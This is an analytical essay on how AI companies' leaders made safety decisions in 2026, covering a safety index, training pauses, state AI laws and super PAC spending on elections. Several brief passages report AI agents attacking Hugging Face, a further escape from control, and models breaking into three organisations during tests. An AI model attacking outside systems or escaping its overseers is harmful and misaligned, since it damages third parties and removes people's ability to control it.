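The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and answers to a questionnaire. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

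| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The industry was weakest on existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for preventing AI from escaping human control or causing a catastrophe on that scale. Even the companies whose leaders talk most about this danger did badly.

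Companies score higher on the index for openness as well as safety. The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. They may be safer, but the experts also had more evidence to credit them with, and answering the questionnaire was an indicator. Endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence was another, so a company lost credit for disagreeing with a particular policy. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

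The institute isn't neutral either. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and several of its reviewers campaign for stricter rules. But the reviewers failed Musk's company even though he signed that letter and gave the institute $10 million in 2015, which is some evidence that they don't favour allies. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed, so the scores don't reflect any improvements companies made in response.

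Founders run at least six of the nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Their scores range from the highest in the index to the lowest. Google DeepMind, whose parent company has a hired chief executive, scored near the top, but one such company is far too few to estimate how founder-run companies differ from others. The index doesn't rate Microsoft, which also has a hired chief executive. A leader's stated fear of AI doesn't predict the score either, since Meta scored twice as high as xAI, whose leader has expressed more fear than Meta's.

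Founders' personal beliefs may also influence their companies more than hired executives' beliefs do. Zuckerberg and Musk have far more control over their companies than most chief executives, so shareholders can't easily force them to hurry or to be careful. If that control gives their beliefs more influence, founder-led companies should vary more than others in how careful they are, even if the average is the same. The index is consistent with this idea but includes too few companies with hired leaders to test it.

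### What prompted the decisions

| Company and date | Leader's stated view | Decision | Cost | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2023 | Nadella wanted to make Google "dance" | Launched a chatbot early, then limited it | Little | Rivalry, then complaints |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Altman opposed mandatory approval before release | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival did | None at the time | Rivalry |
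| xAI, January 2026 | Musk feared a 10–20% chance of AI going bad | Restricted Grok's image tool | Unknown | Public harm and regulators |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Amodei wanted speed with enough care to avoid catastrophe | Dropped its promise to pause | Some trust | Rivalry |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | The same | Held Mythos back | Part of its lead | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Altman was moving towards pacing | Paused some training for two weeks | Weeks of work | Attack on Hugging Face |
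| OpenAI, September 2026 | Altman wanted rapid progress, but slower than possible | Paused training and testing, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A flagship release | A further escape and failed tests |
| Meta, 2026 | Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown | Delayed Muse models | Undisclosed | Safety concerns, by his account |
| Google, October and November 2026 | Kavukcuoglu wanted faster progress and stronger safeguards | Released models rapidly | None from waiting, apart from Carbon's staged release | Probably rivalry |
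| Anthropic, November 2026 | Amodei wanted the industry to slow down | Delayed pretraining and adopted a 14-day wait | At least six weeks | Conviction, by his account |

Both times a company loosened a written promise, it did so because of competition from rivals. Slowdowns more often followed an attack, a failed test or public harm. These incidents also mattered because they were public. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI couldn't have handled it privately as an engineering problem.

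Conviction probably influenced how leaders reacted to the same event. Every AI company learned of the attack on Hugging Face, but only some slowed down afterwards. OpenAI had the strongest reason to do so, since its own agents carried out the attack. Anthropic had also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and in August it said it had halted some cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. Both companies therefore had a reason for caution that rivals without such incidents didn't have.

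The six-week delay in pretraining is better evidence of conviction. Amodei says no incident prompted it, Anthropic was ahead, and no rival had agreed to match it. In the racing model, a company that cares only about winning wouldn't delay under those conditions. But the delay also supports Anthropic's campaign for a law, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that it ends around the time a new Congress begins. It would be stronger evidence of conviction if Anthropic extended it after a rival took the lead.

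Laws had little direct effect in these cases. California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act require companies to assess risks or report serious incidents, but neither required these pauses. The clearest government order was the one suspending Fable 5. Regulators also pushed xAI to restrict Grok, and the prospect of stricter rules may have made other companies more careful.

The founders' ideology is a poor predictor of which companies slowed down. Founders at Anthropic and OpenAI accepted delays, while xAI under its founder and Google under a hired executive kept releasing models. None of the founders treated an incident or a failed test as a reason to stop building for good, and each expected to be able to fix the problem and continue.

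## Political spending and lobbying on AI rules

Laws had little to do with the pauses of 2026, but by then tech leaders were spending heavily to influence future laws. Their spending and lobbying are good evidence of what they want from government but weaker evidence of their reasons.

OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic about $0.7 million. These reports are little help in working out a company's position on AI rules, because companies only have to list the bills they lobbied on, not which side they took. Their letters to legislators and their donations are more informative.

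### State laws and the attempt to override them

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers that broke the rules and caused serious harm.

OpenAI told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Altman had asked Congress for such rules 15 months earlier, but no federal bill was close to passing. Meta, which released open-weight models, objected that developers might be liable for what other people did with their models. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Musk said the decision was a tough call, and he supported the bill although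 it would have covered xAI.

Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to penalise developers before any harm occurred. After legislators made several of these changes, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed at the most expensive models could miss dangers from smaller ones and give the public a false sense of security.

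Wiener succeeded a year later with SB 53, which left out the audits but requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill and pointed out that frontier companies already did much of what it required. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed similar federal or European rules as complying with California's.

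New York Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025 after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) describes it as somewhat stricter than the California law. Jack Clark of Anthropic had worried that an earlier version was too broad, but Amodei writes that his company helped to pass it, along with SB 53 and a similar law in Illinois. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reports that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied aggressively against state safety rules across the country, arguing that such rules could hamper innovation and cause America to lose its lead over China.

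Opponents of state laws also sought federal preemption, a national law that would override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried and failed to revive preemption that winter through the annual defence bill. Trump, who as president can't repeal state laws himself, then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

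Supporters of preemption say that companies would waste a lot of effort complying with 50 sets of rules. That's a good argument for a national standard, but the 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with one. Amodei opposed the ban because he thought ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers, which was less than the mandatory federal rules it had said it preferred to SB 1047.

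The original version of SB 813, a bill in California's 2025–26 session, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Supporters thought private experts would keep up with the technology better than officials. Critics feared that developers would look for lenient certifiers and that injured people would find it harder to sue. Support for the bill might come from a careful company that expected to pass the tests or from a careless one that wanted protection from lawsuits, so support for certification without the legal protection would be better evidence of concern for safety.

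### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

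Companies whose leaders oppose a slowdown and companies whose leaders want one both signed the accord. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, so a signature is weak evidence of what a leader thinks of binding rules. We would learn more from whether the signatories support turning the same commitments into law. Some may have signed to make a law seem unnecessary, and others because they hoped Congress would build on the accord.

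### Who funded the committees

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, but it must disclose its donors and can't coordinate with candidates. A type of non-profit called a 501(c)(4) doesn't have to disclose its donors, but electing candidates can't be its primary activity.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding AI back, according to Fortune (2025). Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), an official filing for the rest of 2025, lists these contributions:

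- $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz's management company on 22 August, half of it attributed to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz
- $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife Anna on 12 September
- $100,000 from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine

The venture firm and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee raised very little after that. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that it had received $75.5 million by the end of March, and the total was $76 million by mid-October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*.

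Leading the Future says it and its affiliates raised more than $140 million. According to NOTUS, Leading the Future's earlier claim of $125 million included non-profit groups, which explains part of the gap between its claims and the main committee's filings. Citation Needed puts the total raised by the network's committees at $80.8 million.

The same money is also easy to count twice. By mid-October the main committee had paid out $52.2 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, mainly American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. Those committees then bought the advertising. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million in independent election spending by the network. Adding this to the main committee's payments would give $89.5 million, more than the whole network had raised.

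Public First Action, a non-profit that supports stricter AI rules, has three affiliated super PACs. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the use of the first donation in federal elections, though many journalists had assumed it would pay for campaign advertising. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that the group couldn't use either donation to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

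This restriction limits election spending less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for polls and public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Non-profits of this type usually keep election spending below half of their total spending, so each restricted dollar also allows almost one more dollar of campaign spending.

Anthropic's leaders and staff have also given their own money, which the committees can use in elections. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. The affiliated Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Although Public First Action's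 main demand of AI companies is transparency, it had also passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs by the spring, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

Meta has funded its own committees, which focus mostly on state elections, a sensible target for a company that wants fewer state laws. Particle News reports $45 million for one committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $65 million for newer ones, though the two sums may overlap. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a public tracker, found only $1.9 million of election spending by Meta's committees up to 22 June.

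| Network | Largest known contributions | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $25 million from the Brockmans | An investment firm and individuals |
| Public First | $40 million from Anthropic, $1 million from Amodei | A company (not for elections) and an individual |
| Meta's committees | At least $65 million from Meta, as reported | A company |

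### Races won and lost

Leading the Future's best-known target was Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. Its network spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Despite the spending advantage, he lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. Attack ads may work better than supportive ones, or Lasher may simply have been the stronger candidate, but we can't tell which from the spending totals.

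*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. They then became much more careful, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won in November, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Public First spent more than $63 million by its own figures.

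Leading the Future's 85% success rate does not show that its spending worked, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 40% chance, we would expect about 41 to win (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2) even if its money had no effect.

Defeats are just as hard to interpret. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, but Republicans were losing across the country. Democrats won 260 House seats, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*, a partisan article that draws on federal filings and election results.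 Graham might have lost even without any connection to AI.

Even if an advertisement won votes, it may have done so for reasons unrelated to AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for fighting back against MAGA, Trump's movement, and Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior", messages that gave neither winner a mandate on AI.

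Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. McAdams called for federal guardrails on AI after his election. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulations.

Money may make more difference in primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates. In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after a Leading the Future committee spent $877,000 to help his opponent, Aaron Flint. In the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), Olszewski said he couldn't compete with that kind of money. But Trump had also endorsed Flint, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Flint lost the general election in November. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would need to compare similar candidates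 who did and didn't receive it, which is difficult because committees prefer candidates who already look likely to win.

Donors can also influence politicians without winning many elections. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes the industry, argued that Leading the Future had tried to scare lawmakers away from AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. By November lawmakers also had reason to fear voters, since two-thirds of those in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. Researchers could test which fear is stronger by tracking how lawmakers vote on AI bills after a committee spends money in their districts.

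Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes. That helps a group that wants to block federal rules, but a federal law preempting state AI laws would normally need 60 votes too. If Congress does nothing, the California and New York laws stay in force, so Leading the Future needs enough votes to pass a preemption law, not just enough to block regulation.

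### Interest and conviction

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies and their leaders. The group, which campaigns for tighter limits on money in politics, argues that the donors want rules that will let them profit from AI. The donors certainly have a financial interest, but a general wish to profit from AI can't explain why Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future want such different rules. A better test of financial motive is whether each side ever accepts rules that burden it more than its rivals.

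Several positions are consistent with the companies' own interests. Anthropic already published its safety procedures when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required less new work from it than from less careful rivals. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken SB 1047, which could have placed a heavier burden on it. Meta was releasing open-weight models when it opposed liability that would have fallen hard on such models.

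Andreessen Horowitz says it defends small startups against rules written for large companies, but the state laws it fought exempt most startups. Those laws do cover OpenAI, in which the firm holds a large stake, according to the Los Angeles Times. Still, Andreessen publicly opposed AI regulation long before he funded Leading the Future, and technology founders in Broockman and colleagues' survey supported free markets even where they had nothing to gain. His donations may well reflect both his beliefs and his financial interests.

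Other cases are harder to explain by self-interest. Amodei opposed the 2025 ban on state laws, which would have freed Anthropic from laws it had to obey. He has since asked Congress to let the government block his own company's models. The waiting period he proposed in November would have held back Anthropic, then in the lead, more than its rivals. But a proposal places no burden on Anthropic until it becomes law. If Congress took up only the parts that burden smaller rivals, Anthropic's decision to support or oppose the bill could be evidence of its motives.

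In early 2026, according to Vox, Amodei refused to let the Defense Department use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration put Anthropic on a national security blacklist that barred other government contractors from doing business with it, and OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work. Anthropic immediately lost business to a rival, which is the opposite of what a company seeking an advantage would want. The refusal may have helped Anthropic recruit people who admired it, but a company interested mainly in money would hardly have chosen such an expensive way to recruit. The dispute was about limits on how customers use AI, not rules about how fast to build it, so it is better evidence that Amodei will give up business for a conviction than that he would accept any particular law.

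Musk's support for SB 1047 fits either explanation. The bill would have restricted xAI, but it would also have restricted OpenAI, which he was suing at the time. He spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit, far more than Leading the Future and Public First combined. His giving was not specifically about AI, so it is weak evidence of what AI rules he wants.

### OpenAI's policy and Brockman's donations

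In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A year earlier, its president and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a committee that wants light regulation. These donations came from the couple, not from OpenAI, which doesn't appear among the listed donors to the network's main committee up to March 2026. That committee took in only about $0.4 million in total over the next six months. OpenAI could have given to the network's non-profit arm, which doesn't have to disclose its donors, but there is no evidence that it did.

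OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, and it may not have given the network money. But the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI's global policy chief was involved in conceiving the group.

OpenAI and Leading the Future agree that federal rules should replace state ones, and they could disagree in good faith about how strict those rules should be. The campaign against Bores is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's call for mandatory rules. Bores had written a state law, but he was running for Congress, where he would have worked on the federal rules that OpenAI says it wants. Leading the Future could answer that he would also have defended state laws against preemption. Brockman may not have approved the group's involvement in each race, but the group had announced from the start that it would oppose politicians like Bores.

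Brockman later withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's employees pushed back strongly after Bores's defeat. The New York Times reported the withdrawal in September, the same month OpenAI called for mandatory rules. In November, Brockman joined Altman in proposing limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind after the attack on Hugging Face, or he may have wanted to avoid conflict with his staff. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler put the couple's total political giving for the 2026 elections at $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. A large donation to candidates who support binding federal rules would be much better evidence that he had changed his mind than a cancelled donation to their opponents.
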